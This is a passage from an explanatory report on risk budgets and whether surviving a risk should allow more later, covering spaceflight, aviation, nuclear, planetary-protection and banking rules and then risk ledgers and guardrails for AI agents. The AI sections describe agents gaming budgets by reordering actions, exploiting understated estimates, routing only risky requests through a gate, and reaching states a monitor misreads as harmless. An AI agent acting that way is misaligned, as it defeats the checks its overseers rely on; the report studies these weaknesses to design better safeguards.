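Another assumption is that, apart from conditions outside the boundary, past actions affect the expected loss only through total exposure. This is false if the order of the actions matters. For example, deleting an old backup is much safer after a risky database change has succeeded than before the change, though both orders might add the same exposure. Chen acknowledges that an agent could then lower its charges by reordering its actions. The proof is simple arithmetic, so the protection depends mostly on how well the contract meets these assumptions.

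In the other main result, a gate keeps a ledger of charges against the budget. Exact risks are hard to calculate in time, so the gate subtracts an upper estimate for each action the agent takes. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the gate blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or refers it to a person. With a budget of 100 units and an upper estimate of 30 per action, the agent can take three actions, which leaves 10 units. The balance stays at 10 even if the true charges were only 12 each, which would have left 64.

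Chen proves that, with a stated probability such as 95%, the true charges add up to no more than the original budget. The proof requires all the upper estimates to hold at once with that probability. It isn't enough for each estimate to be 99% reliable, because over a hundred actions with independent errors, the chance that every estimate holds is only 37%.

This is harder when the agent responds to the estimates, because it will tend to choose actions with low estimated risk, including those whose risk the estimate understates. Chen notes that common statistical methods for setting such bounds assume that new cases resemble old ones, which is generally false when an agent uses the bounds to choose its actions. The guarantee also covers only the charges to the budget, so it doesn't cap actual losses or show that the agent behaves more safely overall.

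### Rolling windows and fixed periods

Chen lists rolling time windows among the defences against gaming. With a 1% budget for each calendar year, an agent can take a 1% risk on 31 December and another on 1 January. With a rolling twelve-month window, the first risk counts against the budget until the following December, so the total in any twelve months is at most 1%.

Fixed periods also encourage teams to use up their remaining budget. A team with a large unused budget in the last week of a quarter will lose it when the quarter ends, so it has a reason to push out risky releases. Under a rolling window, any risk the team takes reduces how much more risk it can take for the full length of the window, whatever the date.

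If a budget counts realised losses over a fixed period, the effect of bad luck depends on when in the period it occurs. When a team's budget renews each quarter, an outage on 30 March stops counting two days later, while the same outage on 2 January can hold back releases for almost three months. Thurgood's policy for an imaginary online game counts outages over the preceding four weeks, so every outage counts for the same length of time.

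Neither a rolling window nor a calendar-year budget stops risk from building up over the years, as it does with repeated resets. The rolling window removes old charges gradually and the calendar year removes them all at once, but both eventually let the agent take the same amount of risk again. Risk also builds up across model releases when a developer holds each new release to the same limit.

Dropping old charges from the budget is reasonable for downtime, since an hour's outage last spring does no harm to a customer today. It makes less sense for permanent losses, such as unrecoverable data. An operator who wants to limit the chance of ever losing the data needs a cap that lasts as long as the data matter, and can add a rolling window to limit how quickly the agent uses up that cap. With a 5% lifetime cap and a 1% yearly window, an agent that always uses its full allowance reaches the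 cap after about five years. It then has to stop taking actions that put the data at risk, unless someone openly decides to accept more risk.

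## How do safety regulators treat risks already survived?

Safety regulators disagree about whether a risk already survived should reduce the risk allowed later. The US launch regulator starts a new risk budget when a spacecraft is ready to return to Earth, however risky its launch was. The old rules for Mars missions counted successive missions against a single budget. Bank supervisors treat a run of large losses as evidence that a bank's risk model is wrong. Aircraft and nuclear regulators are more concerned with periods when something has already failed and the risk is temporarily far above its average.

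| Field | Measure of risk | When the limit applies | Effect of good luck | Effect of bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceflight | Expected casualties among the public | Before launch and again before re-entry | A spacecraft that reaches orbit gets a separate limit for its return | Engineers must deal with safety problems before the next flight |
| Aircraft | Chance of a catastrophic failure | When the regulator approves a design | None | The regulator may accept a higher risk for a short time |
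| Nuclear power | Chance of damage to the reactor core | Over a year, and while equipment is out of service | None | The plant has a limited time to make repairs |
| Mars missions, until the 1980s | Chance of contaminating the planet | Over the whole period of exploration | None | None, because nobody could observe it |
| Banking | Daily trading losses beyond the model's forecast | Over the past 250 business days | None | The bank must hold more capital |

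### Separate limits for launch and re-entry

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and re-entries in the United States. It limits the expected number of casualties, which is the average number of people outside the operation whom a flight would kill or seriously injure. Until 2016, a spacecraft that was due to return had a single limit for its launch and re-entry together, 30 expected casualties from debris per million missions. The FAA combined them because separate limits of 30 each would have allowed a total of 60.

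In 2010 SpaceX asked for permission to launch a capsule and bring it back with total expected casualties of 47 per million. The launch and the re-entry were each below 30 per million, and the FAA granted a waiver. The FAA decided that the re-entry was a separate event because the capsule would first check its own systems in orbit, and the results would determine whether it came down.

The FAA then proposed separate limits for all such missions. One reason it gave in the Federal Register (2014), the US government's official journal, was that the shared limit treated identical launches differently. A rocket carrying a satellite could use the full 30, but if the same rocket carried a capsule, the launch had to be safer to leave some of the 30 for the capsule's return.

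Another reason was that a shared limit permitted a riskier re-entry when the launch was less reliable. If the launch uses 10 of the 30 and always succeeds, the re-entry may add 20. If half of all launches fail, only half of the missions reach re-entry, so each re-entry may carry a risk of 40 and the average total per mission is still 30. The cave rover exploited this weakness. A separate limit removes it because the re-entry has to be safe enough assuming the launch succeeded.

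The FAA also argued that it made no sense to restrict a re-entry decision because of a past launch that the operator could no longer affect. Hammond's argument about past risks leads to the same conclusion. But the operator could have affected the launch beforehand, and a shared limit would have made it plan the launch and re-entry together. The FAA's argument is stronger when one company launches a capsule and another brings it back, since the second company never had control over the launch.

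Launch and re-entry also endanger different people. A launch mostly affects people near the site or under the rocket's path, while the risk from re-entry is often spread over everyone living in a wide band of latitudes. As with the customers whose databases were at risk, someone who was never exposed to the launch can't complain that it used up part of their allowance.

The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) finalized separate risk limits for launch and re-entry, and raised them. Launches may now cause up to 100 expected casualties per million flights from debris, toxic release and blast combined, and re-entries may cause another 100 per million.

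Suborbital flights, which go up and come straight down, kept a single risk limit. The company Sierra Nevada wanted separate limits for the ascent and the descent because each involves its own operational decisions. Another company, XCOR, replied that nothing happens between the two phases that could prevent the descent, which begins about four minutes after launch in most designs. The FAA agreed with XCOR. Its test for setting a new limit is therefore whether someone can still make a real choice, and an operator could apply the same test to an AI agent's work. An agent that has started a set of linked database changes and can't safely stop would stay under its original limit, as a suborbital rocket does.

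### How much risk the separate limits add

Suppose 10,000 missions use their full limits and 90% of launches succeed. The launches cause 1 expected casualty and the 9,000 re-entries cause 0.9, for a total of 1.9. A shared limit of 100 per million would have allowed 1. The old limit of 30 per million allowed 0.3, although it covered only debris. Giving launch and re-entry separate limits therefore added 0.9 expected casualties to the permitted risk, slightly more than the 0.7 added by raising the limit from 30 to 100.

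The FAA applies a new risk limit after a mission survives a step, like an operator who resets the database agent's budget after each success. But the FAA set its limits for launch and reentry before the missions flew, so anyone can calculate in advance that the two together allow at most 200 expected casualties per million missions.

Rounding makes the true maximum somewhat higher. The FAA states the limit to one significant digit, so a calculated risk of 149 per million rounds down to 100 and complies. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, objected that the difference between 100 and 149 is real, and that the FAA had in effect raised its limit to 50% above the Air Force's and NASA's.

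The FAA replied that nobody can calculate these risks precisely enough for the difference to matter. For one flight of SpaceX's Falcon 9, two equally acceptable methods gave failure probabilities about 40% apart. The uncertainty is even larger for new rockets. After two successful flights, the FAA's standard method gives a failure probability of 28%, and there is about a 20% chance that the true probability is at least twice as high.

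These figures show that the estimates are rough, but not why the operator should benefit from the rounding. ACTA suggested a limit of 90 per million, also to one digit, which would have allowed calculated risks up to about 95. The FAA rejected this, saying it would still imply too much precision.

ACTA also noted that neither account covers a capsule that fails its check in orbit. The operator can't bring it down deliberately, but its orbit will eventually decay and it may fall anywhere along its path. The FAA accepted that its rules leave out this risk, because the law lets it license only deliberate re-entries. The total therefore omits one of the unlucky outcomes, much as it would if the database operator left out the risk of reversing the changes after finding a corrupted table.

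The rule now in force, eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements*, keeps the two limits of 100 per million. It counts re-entry risk starting at the final health check before the spacecraft leaves orbit. It also limits the risk to any one member of the public to one in a million for each launch and one in a million for each re-entry.

### Safe flights as an argument for a higher limit

The 2014 proposal relied partly on past success. The Air Force had made more than 5,000 launches under the limit of 30 before raising it. The Federal Register notice also said that more than 100 US launches and re-entries had significantly exceeded 100 expected casualties per million, and that nobody on the ground had been hurt.

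ACTA and an individual commenter warned against basing a higher limit on a small number of successes. The FAA denied doing this. It said that the law allows it to regulate only as much as public safety requires, and that the Air Force and NASA had examined the data and found no case for a stricter limit. But the Air Force had changed its own limit because of operating experience, so the safe flights still influenced the decision indirectly.

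The past launches were weak evidence for the new limit. A hundred flights at that limit, 100 expected casualties per million, would cause 0.01 casualties on average. If the true risk were ten times higher, they would cause 0.1, and a clean record would still be very likely. Even if none of the 5,000 Air Force launches hurt anyone, the rule of three would show only that the chance of hurting someone was below about 0.06% per launch, which is six times the new limit of 0.01%.

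The FAA used this reasoning when Orbital Sciences asked for a higher limit on the risk to each individual. The FAA answered that a clean record was the expected result with a limit of one in a million and at most a few thousand US launches, so the record didn't justify relaxing the rule. It also refused Blue Origin's request for a collective limit of 1,000 per million, because too few flights had run risks above 100 per million.

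Under the current rule, a safe flight can change the risk estimate for the next one. The eCFR text requires operators to compare each flight's data with the assumptions behind their safety analysis. They must resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again, and address any anomaly that matters to public safety. An operator following this rule with the shuttle's O-rings would have had to explain the first erosion before launching again, even though the flight had succeeded. But an operator can still explain a warning wrongly, as NASA's engineers did.

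SpARC450, a committee that advises the FAA on these rules and represents the industry's views, wants fewer flights to count as mishaps. An operator whose test rocket explodes inside the area it has cleared may have to investigate formally and stop flying that vehicle. The committee argues that this punishes companies for failing safely, and it wants such events classed as anomalies instead. The change would speed up testing, but operators would formally investigate fewer failures that hurt nobody, and some of those failures could show that the next flight is riskier than the operator thinks.

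### Limits for when something has already failed

A limit on average casualties can allow rare failures that are extremely dangerous. If a failure happens once in 10,000 flights and hurts half a person on average when it does, it adds only 50 casualties per million flights, which is half the limit. But people under the rocket's path would be in great danger on the flight where it happened.

The eCFR rule therefore adds a separate requirement that assumes the failure has occurred. In areas the operator doesn't control, any reasonably foreseeable failure should cause no more than one expected casualty per thousand failures. The failure in the example would cause 500 per thousand. An operator that exceeds the limit must be able to abort the flight or show that the vehicle is reliable enough.

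A similar rule covers rockets that drift off course. When the rocket can still complete a useful mission, the operator may let it continue only if its new path would have met the ordinary casualty limit had it been planned. The operator can't argue that such drifts are rare and that most flights are safer. Gan and Mandal's limits for each state work the same way.

SpARC450 considers the requirement for rare failures almost unworkable for re-entry. Debris could fall across a huge area, which makes the calculation very hard, and a capsule that is already falling can rarely abort. Making the vehicle more reliable doesn't help with the calculation either, because the calculation assumes a failure. The committee would instead require operators to show that such events are "extremely remote", which would make the rule depend mainly on probability again.

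In November 2026 the FAA proposed a narrower change, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). For vehicles that fall from orbit uncontrolled, operators could skip the casualty calculation if they show that the vehicle would break into pieces unlikely to injure several people at once. Under another proposal, operators setting the limits at which they abort a flight would calculate one average for each type of failure, covering both aborted and non-aborted flights. Some applicants had calculated the two separately. An average is simpler, but a low figure for one outcome can hide a high figure for the other. Neither proposal is in force, and the public can comment until 9 December.

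### Hidden faults in aircraft

Aircraft have the same problem with averages, and it is worse because the crew may not know that anything has failed. Suppose an accident requires two failures. A backup valve can jam without anyone noticing, and the main valve can then fail in flight. Engineers write the average risk per flight hour as roughly

average risk = (a × T / 2) × b,

where a is the hourly chance that the backup jams, T is the number of hours between inspections and b is the hourly chance that the main valve fails. The part in brackets is the share of flying time with the backup jammed. It contains T/2 because a fault that can begin at any time between two inspections lasts, on average, for half of that interval.

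If a main system and its backup each have a one in a million chance of failing per hour, and mechanics inspect the backup every 2,000 hours, the backup is jammed 0.1% of the time on average. The average risk of having neither system is then one in a billion per hour. But on a flight that takes off with the backup already jammed, the risk is one in a million per hour, a thousand times higher. Safety engineers call this the specific risk of that flight.

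Inspecting the backup ten times as often would reduce the average risk to a tenth, but a flight with a jammed backup would be as dangerous as before. To make that flight safer, the manufacturer would have to improve the main valve or add another backup. A regulator that looks only at average risk can't distinguish these design changes from more frequent inspections.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardises how manufacturers assess such systems on large aeroplanes, including flight controls and engines. The trade publication AIN (2024) reported that the rule is meant to reduce potentially catastrophic risks from hidden failures in critical systems. The proposal behind it, Federal Register's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), calls the case in the example a "catastrophic single latent failure plus one", meaning that one part has already failed unnoticed and one more failure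 would be catastrophic.

This differs from the conditional limits considered so far because a pilot can't respond to a fault that nobody has detected, whereas the cave rover could change its route after a rocky reading. The manufacturer therefore has to limit the risk through the design. A safe flight doesn't show that the backup works, because an aircraft that lands with a jammed backup leaves the same record as one in perfect condition.

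When engineers discover a fault in aircraft already in service, the FAA may temporarily accept more risk, as it mentions in defending its launch limits. Under its guidance on engines in service, the acceptable short-term risks are orders of magnitude greater than the long-term ones. A strict conditional limit would ground every affected aircraft at once. The FAA's approach is closer to a fallback for an agent that has no action within its limit, with the important addition that the higher risk is acceptable only for a short time.

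### Equipment out of service at nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's risk also rises when safety equipment isn't working, but in this case the operators usually know about it and can decide how long to keep running. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a guide on changing how long a plant may run with a given piece of equipment out of service. Operators typically ask for more time, or for less frequent tests. In 1993 the NRC said it expected them to use any available risk assessments of their plant when preparing such requests.

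The usual measure is the increase in the chance of damage to the reactor core while the equipment is missing, multiplied by how long it is missing:

added risk = (risk rate during the repair − normal risk rate) × time.

In an invented example, a plant has a normal risk of 10 in a million per year, which rises to 100 in a million per year while mechanics repair an emergency generator. A 14-day repair adds about 3.5 in a million, so three such repairs in a year would roughly double the plant's risk for that year. A limit on each repair wouldn't prevent that, so the plant also needs a running total of the added risk.

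If the mechanics finish in 4 days, the added risk is only about 1 in a million. The plant can use the remaining 2.5 in a million for a later repair, because it never ran that risk. If the repair takes all 14 days, the full 3.5 in a million counts as used, even if nothing goes wrong.

The running total and the limit on a single repair address different dangers. A plant might have plenty of its yearly allowance left and still be in a state too dangerous to continue for even a day, for example if a second generator fails while the first is under repair.

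### One contamination limit for all missions to Mars

Probes from Earth can carry microbes to Mars, where they might grow and ruin the search for native life. In 1964 COSPAR, an international committee of space scientists, set a standard for each spacecraft, which according to the National Academies limited the probability that a single living organism was aboard. Two years later, COSPAR asked countries to limit the total probability of contaminating the planet over a stated period. The National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report* gives the limit as 1 in 1,000 for each planet. In 1969 COSPAR applied it to the whole period of biological exploration, which was to end in 1988.

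All missions therefore drew on one risk budget, which COSPAR divided among the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries. NASA's planetary quarantine officer divided the American share among missions, based on the number and kinds of missions NASA expected to fly. Each of the two Viking spacecraft that went to Mars in the 1970s had its own fraction of that share.

Engineers then looked for every way a mission might use up its share. *The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model*, a memorandum from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory about a Mars mission planned for 1973, set out to identify every conceivable source of contamination in order to work out what the hardware and mission design had to achieve.

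Each mission's share of the allowed risk had to change when plans changed. Suppose a country is allowed a total contamination risk of 400 in a million and expects to fly eight missions, so each gets 50. After three flights, 250 is left. If the country then cancels three of the remaining five, the last two can have 125 each. The increase comes from the cancelled missions' shares, so it doesn't depend on whether the first three flights contaminated anything.

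The risk budget for later Mars landings couldn't have depended on whether earlier ones had contaminated the planet, because nobody knew. From Earth, a lander that carried microbes to Mars would look just like a clean one. The database agent's operator can see that the data are safe after a step, but contamination from the first Mars landing might still be spreading unnoticed years later. The survival formula's small allowance for getting through a step doesn't apply either, since no one has confirmed that the mission avoided contamination.

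However, new knowledge could change the estimated chance of contamination, which included the probability that an organism from Earth would grow on the planet. In 1978 a US scientific committee recommended new values for this probability, low enough that probes to Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune no longer needed any decontamination to meet the policy.

A revision like this applies to past missions as well as future ones. If scientists conclude that microbes are ten times less likely to grow on a planet than they thought, the chance that an earlier probe contaminated it is also ten times lower. Reducing the risk counted against the budget for that probe doesn't reward luck, because nobody knows yet whether it contaminated the planet, and the figure is an estimate of the chance that it did.

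Some critics of the approach thought the limit was too strict if meeting it delayed missions, since a delay also means losing scientific knowledge. Others objected that the inputs were too uncertain, and a shared budget makes that worse, because an error in the probability of growth affects every mission's share.

In the 1980s COSPAR replaced the shared probability with categories based on the destination and the type of mission. A lander must meet stricter cleanliness rules than a probe that flies past, and a lander that searches for life must meet stricter rules still. Engineers can check compliance directly, for example by counting spores on the spacecraft. But a standard for each mission doesn't limit the total risk, so the chance of contaminating Mars can grow with the number of landings.

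### A yearly account for launches

Launch licensing has the same gap, because each flight is allowed the full casualty limit no matter how many others fly that year. SpaceX's Elon Musk wants as many as 10,000 launches a year of the company's Starship rocket by 2030. If each launch used the whole limit, the expected number of casualties among people outside aircraft would be about one a year.

One remedy the FAA suggested to SpARC450 was a yearly risk budget for the entire industry. Its size would depend on the industry's value to the country compared with other forms of transport, and rockets that can carry more might get higher limits per mission. Some committee members were interested, but the committee didn't reach agreement. It instead asked the FAA to consider whether the current limits are too strict, noting that they are more than 15 years old and now have to cover additional risks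 to ships.

Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*, reported that until recently the FAA allowed at most 6,412 aircraft in any 12 months to cross the outer parts of the areas near launches where debris might fall. The cap gave 95% confidence that no crossing would lead to a fatal accident in 80 years. That is about 513,000 crossings, which implies an assumed risk of roughly one in ten million for each.

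The cap applied to crossings within a rolling window, and a crossing counted even if no debris fell. In June 2026 the FAA removed the cap, although it still bars aircraft from the most dangerous areas. An individual flight through the outer area may be no riskier than before, but with more launches and no cap on crossings, the chance of at least one accident can rise even if no flight exceeds its risk limit.

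### Bank losses as evidence of a faulty model

Banks have to hold capital to cover possible trading losses, and many use their own models to estimate those losses. This gives them a reason to prefer models that produce low estimates. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, therefore adopted a test in 1996 that compares a bank's forecasts with its results.

Under the Basel rules, a bank's market risk model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *CA-9.6 Backtesting*, in its version of the rule, calls a day with a larger loss an "exception". Supervisors count the exceptions over the past 250 business days, and an accurate model should average 2.5. The bank then multiplies its model's measure of market risk by a number that depends on the count. In the BIS text of the rules, the multiplier is 1.50 for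 up to four exceptions. It rises to 1.70 at five and reaches 2.00 at ten. In simplified terms, a bank whose model measures its market risk at $100 million would have to hold $150 million in capital with four exceptions and $170 million with five.

The increase from 1.50 to 1.70 is about the size needed to correct the model's apparent error. Five exceptions in 250 days is 2%, which suggests that the model's 99% forecast covers only 98% of days. If daily results follow a bell curve, a true 99% forecast is 2.33 standard deviations from the average, and a 98% forecast is 2.05. To correct the error, the bank has to multiply its estimate by 2.33/2.05, or about 1.13, and 1.50 times 1.13 is about 1.70.

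| Exceptions in 250 days | Basel multiplier | 1.50 × the correction for a bell curve | Chance of at least this many with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 10.8% |
| 7 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 0.03% |

The higher multiplier therefore has much the same effect as revising the estimate of risk. A bank with five exceptions has to hold more capital because its model probably understates its losses, rather than because it has used up an allowance for bad days.

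The drawback, shown in the last column, is that if the days are independent, about one accurate model in nine will have five or more exceptions by chance, and its bank will face a higher requirement even though the model is accurate. The Basel text says that accurate models can fall in this middle range of five to nine exceptions, but correctly adds that such results are more likely with inaccurate ones. A model that actually covers only 98% of days has a 56% chance of five or more exceptions, about five times the chance for an accurate model.

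The test also misses many bad models. The same 98% model has a 44% chance of staying at four exceptions or fewer in a given year, which would leave the bank's multiplier unraised. Supervisors could catch more bad models by raising the multiplier at three exceptions, but they would then also penalize an accurate model 46% of the time.

The multiplier is 1.50 whether a bank has no exceptions in a year or four, even though a year with none is considerably stronger evidence about the model than a year with exactly five. A year without exceptions is about 13 times as likely with an accurate model as with the 98% one, while five exceptions favour the worse model by less than three to one. One justification for not lowering the multiplier after a quiet year is that markets can be calm and never test the model. A lower multiplier would also let banks hold less capital after a long calm period, when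 a model based on recent data may already be too optimistic.

The count doesn't reflect the size of each loss. A loss just beyond the forecast and a loss ten times larger each count as one exception, so a bank with a single enormous loss can keep the lowest multiplier. Five exceptions in one week of market panic count the same as five spread over the year, although the clustered ones may share a cause and be closer to a single piece of evidence. Exceptions drop out of the count after 250 business days, so the multiplier can return to 1.50 even if the bank has never corrected its model.

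## How do risk ledgers for AI agents treat lucky outcomes?

In 2026, Wang and Mohammadi each proposed a ledger for AI agents that subtracts an action's estimated risk before the agent acts and doesn't restore it just because no harm followed. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts a score for what each step actually did, so a lucky step leaves more budget for later ones. *CENTRY* keeps no account of past risk and repeatedly re-estimates how much of its budget a system is using. Many guardrails for agents have no ledger.

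### Guardrails that check one action at a time

A simple guardrail compares the risk of each proposed action with a fixed threshold, as *CORA* (2026) does for agents that operate mobile phones. *CORA* scores each action's risk from 0 to 1, based on the screenshot, the user's goal and the recent history. The agent carries out the action if the score is at or below the threshold. Calibration sets the threshold to limit the rate of harmful actions per step.

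A guardrail that limits only the risk of each step doesn't limit the total, so it in effect resets the budget after every action. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in a thousand steps is about 63%. Lucky and unlucky outcomes don't change the threshold, although they may change the next action's score.

Making each action safer may not help if the number of actions also grows. Wang considers agents that pass their authority on to other agents, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each agent passes its authority to 0.6 others on average, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1.2%. If the average is 1.4, the chance is 51.9%, and cutting each agent's risk to one in 100,000 only lowers it to 51.1%. There is a 51.1% chance that the family of agents never dies out, and an endless series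 of small independent risks eventually produces a catastrophe.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics for an earlier guardrail of this type, which would reject an action whose probability of harm might be too high. Nobody knows the true probability, so the guardrail compares many theories of how the world works. It multiplies each theory's probability, given the data, by the chance of harm the theory predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product.

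This is much more cautious than using the average prediction. In the account-merging example, thirty safe runs lowered the average risk to 0.51%, with a 4.2% chance that the script was faulty. The guardrail would still use the faulty script's 10% risk, because 4.2% times 10% is more than 95.8% times 0.1%. It would switch to the sound script's 0.1% after 45 safe runs.

A series of safe outcomes therefore changes the guardrail's estimate, but only as evidence about the script. This evidence can be misleading, since a faulty script has a 0.9% chance of completing 45 runs safely. Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound eventually holds if the data are independent and the true theory is among those considered, but the guardrail still judges one action at a time.

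Later designs also assess risk over the whole run or deployment. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail that withholds a prediction if releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by a set factor or more, compared with giving no prediction. If the factor is 1.1, ten predictions that each narrowly pass could together multiply the odds by up to 2.6. The design therefore has a separate threshold for the risk that remains across the entire deployment with the guardrail in place.

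*G-CARB* (2026) shows how averaging loss over many harmless steps can hide a harmful one. Suppose an agent reads a private file and later sends the contents to an outsider. The loss for the whole run is 1, because a leak happened. The average loss per step is 0.1 in a ten-step run and 0.01 in a hundred-step run. An agent that leaked data in every hundred-step run could therefore meet a limit of 1% per step.

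*G-CARB* limits harm over the whole run, which can block a lot of useful work. Suppose a gate can't distinguish leaks from harmless messages within a certain group, and a fifth of the messages in that group are leaks. If the operator allows a leak in 5% of runs, the gate has to stop at least 75% of the group's harmless messages.

*DreamGuard* (2026) checks each step and adds a score for the risk that has built up over the run, so it can interrupt an action that looks harmless by itself but would complete something dangerous. That score predicts where the run is heading, so it doesn't cap total risk the way a budget does.

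### Charging an agent when it gets permission to act

Wang's ledger, Progressive Risk Vesting, caps total risk. An agent can create as many helpers as its computing budget allows, provided they work in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which they can't cause the harm that the risk budget covers. The gatekeeping program deducts from the risk budget only when it approves an irreversible action, so plans abandoned before approval use none of it.

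Charging for a candidate only when the agent uses it lets the agent compare more options. Wang simulated a lead agent that generates candidate solutions, scores them imperfectly and uses the one with the best score. The risk budget was 5%, and each charge was 1%. When the program charged for every candidate created, the agent could create only five. When it charged only for the candidate used, the total charge was 1% however many the agent created. The best number was then fourteen, and the average result, after a deduction for computing, was about 6% better.

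The guarantee needs two conditions. Let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th approved action causes a catastrophe, aᵢ the charge for that action, and δ the whole budget. The conditions are

P(Hᵢ | everything known before action i) ≤ aᵢ

and, in every possible run,

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … ≤ δ.

The theorem's conclusion is that the chance of a catastrophe at any point is then at most δ. By Boole's inequality, that chance is at most the sum of the probabilities P(Hᵢ). Each P(Hᵢ) is the average of the conditional probability in the first condition over all possible histories before action i, so it is at most the average of aᵢ. The sum is therefore at most the average total charge, which is at most δ because the total charge never exceeds δ in any run. This holds for the first n actions for every n, so it also covers a run with no fixed end.

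The proof doesn't require the actions to be independent or chosen in advance. The agent can change its plans after good or bad news, and the guarantee still holds as long as every charge is high enough given that news.

Suppose the database agent has a 1% risk budget and the ledger deducts 0.3% for each change. The first three changes leave 0.7%, 0.4% and then 0.1%, so the program refuses the fourth, however well the first three went. It would also refuse the fourth if the ledger compounded the risks instead of adding them. Three independent changes at 0.3% carry a combined risk of 0.897%, and by the survival formula an agent that gets through them may run a further risk of only about 0.104%.

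Refunding each charge after a success would break the second condition, because the charges in a lucky run could add up to any amount.

After the refusal, the agent can request a smaller change, such as one to a single table at a charge of 0.1%. It can also make the fourth change if the results of the first three justify lowering the risk estimate for that change to 0.1%.

Retries are charged too. If the second change times out after going live and the agent runs it again, the two attempts use 0.6%. A request that a person approves is still charged, because it goes back through the same gate. If the agent gets database credentials for an hour instead of permission for one change, the charge has to cover everything it could do with them in that hour.

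An agent can also give part of its budget to other agents, but all the balances together can't exceed the original. An agent that starts with 1% might keep 0.4% and give 0.3% to each of two helpers. Handing over work therefore doesn't create a new budget, whereas it did when the database operator opened a separate ledger for the second agent.

### When an average estimate is wrong for the chosen action

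The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a monitor can be right on average and still underestimate the risk of the changes an agent requests. Suppose half of the proposed database changes are harmless, half carry a 0.6% risk, and the monitor reports 0.3% for every change. The lead agent may be able to finish the harmless work in the sandbox and request permission only for the risky changes, so every request carries a 0.6% risk. After three approvals, the ledger shows 0.9%, while the true risk is 1.8%.

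Wang uses an example like this to explain why each estimate must account for how the agent picked the request. In a chain of agents, the error can grow at every level if each agent passes on only its hardest cases. Retries have the same problem. An agent usually retries a change because something went wrong, so the retry may be riskier than an average change of that kind.

*CASEL* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own safety bound. The method finds a score below which an agent may act without further checks, and it bounds the average harm across all actions below that score. The bound doesn't cover the case where an agent uses only some of those actions and they happen to be the most harmful ones.

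Even the average takes a lot of data to establish. For one threshold fixed in advance, *CASEL* uses a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. With probability 1 − δ (here δ is the chance that the bound is wrong, not the budget),

true rate of harm ≤ observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of test actions below the threshold. With 1,000 test actions and no harm at all, the 95% bound is 3.9%. Getting it down to 0.3%, the charge for one database change, would take about 166,000 test actions. Each has to come from a separate run, because actions within a run affect one another. The rule of three would need only about 1,000 safe runs, though it applies only if none of them does harm.

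Wang acknowledges that the theorem assumes valid estimates and doesn't show how to obtain them. The simulations are also synthetic, so they don't measure how safe a real system would be. Chen's insurance-style gate has the same weakness.

### Reserving a share of the budget

Mohammadi's irreversibility budget is an account shared by a fleet of agents, and it handles each action in up to three stages. Before an agent buys something, the system reserves a charge, which must fit within the budgets of the agent, its team and the company. A $40,000 order reserves $20,800, or 52% of its value. The system confirms the charge if the purchase goes ahead, and refunds it if the agent cancels or the company later reverses the purchase.

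Refunding a reversed purchase does give credit for an outcome, since the supplier might have refused to take the goods back. That is reasonable here because the company's tolerance is a sum of money, and once the money has come back, the company can risk it again without exceeding the tolerance. The system has nothing to refund after a database change that happened to go well, because nobody reversed anything.

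Mohammadi's simulation didn't include refunds. Each of its 300 runs followed fifty purchasing agents for 1,000 time steps, with a company tolerance of $250,000. For fifty of those steps, an alert about rising prices made every agent a hundred times more likely to propose a purchase. When the only controls were a $50,000 limit on each purchase and a limit on how often each agent could buy, every purchase passed its check, but the fleet exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs. It lost about $600,000 on average, or 2.4 times the tolerance.

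With the shared ledger, the fleet never exceeded the tolerance and lost about 48% of it on average. That average stayed near 48% at every fleet size. With separate checks, larger fleets lost more, and a thousand agents lost 48 times the tolerance.

The 0.48 figure comes from how the ledger treats luck. The ledger charges 52% of each purchase to the budget, but the average loss is 25%, and 25 divided by 52 is 0.48. When the budget runs out, the company has typically lost only about $120,000. Under a realised-loss ledger, the agents could keep buying with the other $130,000.

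A company that finds this too cautious can set a larger budget in advance instead of adjusting it for luck. In the simulation, overspending became more common once the budget passed one and a half times the tolerance, and at twice the tolerance it happened in up to a third of runs.

A drawback of the ledger's caution was that it allowed only 14% of the proposed purchases during the price alert, and routine purchases then had to wait until the budget renewed. Mohammadi tested letting a person approve a limited number of extra purchases from a separate, recorded allowance. This let 93% of the later routine purchases go ahead and added $75,000 of exposure. No one described the extra risk as budget that the agents had earned.

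Renewing the budget at the end of each window brings back some of the risk the ledger keeps out. In a test with three windows, an attacker who spread a series of transactions across all three got 72% of the series through. A longer-term cap of 1.5 times the tolerance didn't solve this, because it either shut the fleet down or had no effect.

### Why a breaker acts too late

A circuit breaker would seem to offer the same protection while blocking fewer purchases. It is a realised-loss ledger that automatically stops every agent when the losses that have occurred add up to the tolerance. The table gives the average loss for fifty agents under each method.

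| Method | Loss as a multiple of the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Separate check on each purchase | 2.4 |
| Breaker that registers losses 50 time steps late | 2.2 |
| Breaker that registers losses at once | 1.03 |
| Shared ledger | 0.48 |

A purchase commits the company's money before anyone knows how much of it is recoverable. With a delay of fifty steps, as long as the price alert lasts, the breaker has a nearly full balance while the agents make most of their purchases, and it stops them only after they have committed the money.

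The breaker without a delay did fairly well only because each purchase was small compared with the tolerance, so the last purchase before the stop took the total just over the limit. If a single action can destroy the database, even a breaker that reacts instantly will trip only after the data are gone.

A circuit breaker also depends on an accurate record of losses. Bengio and colleagues describe how an agent might reach unusual states in which a monitor records no harm even though harm has occurred. Such an agent would appear lucky, and any ledger based on recorded losses would allow it to continue.

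### When every agent has the same bad luck

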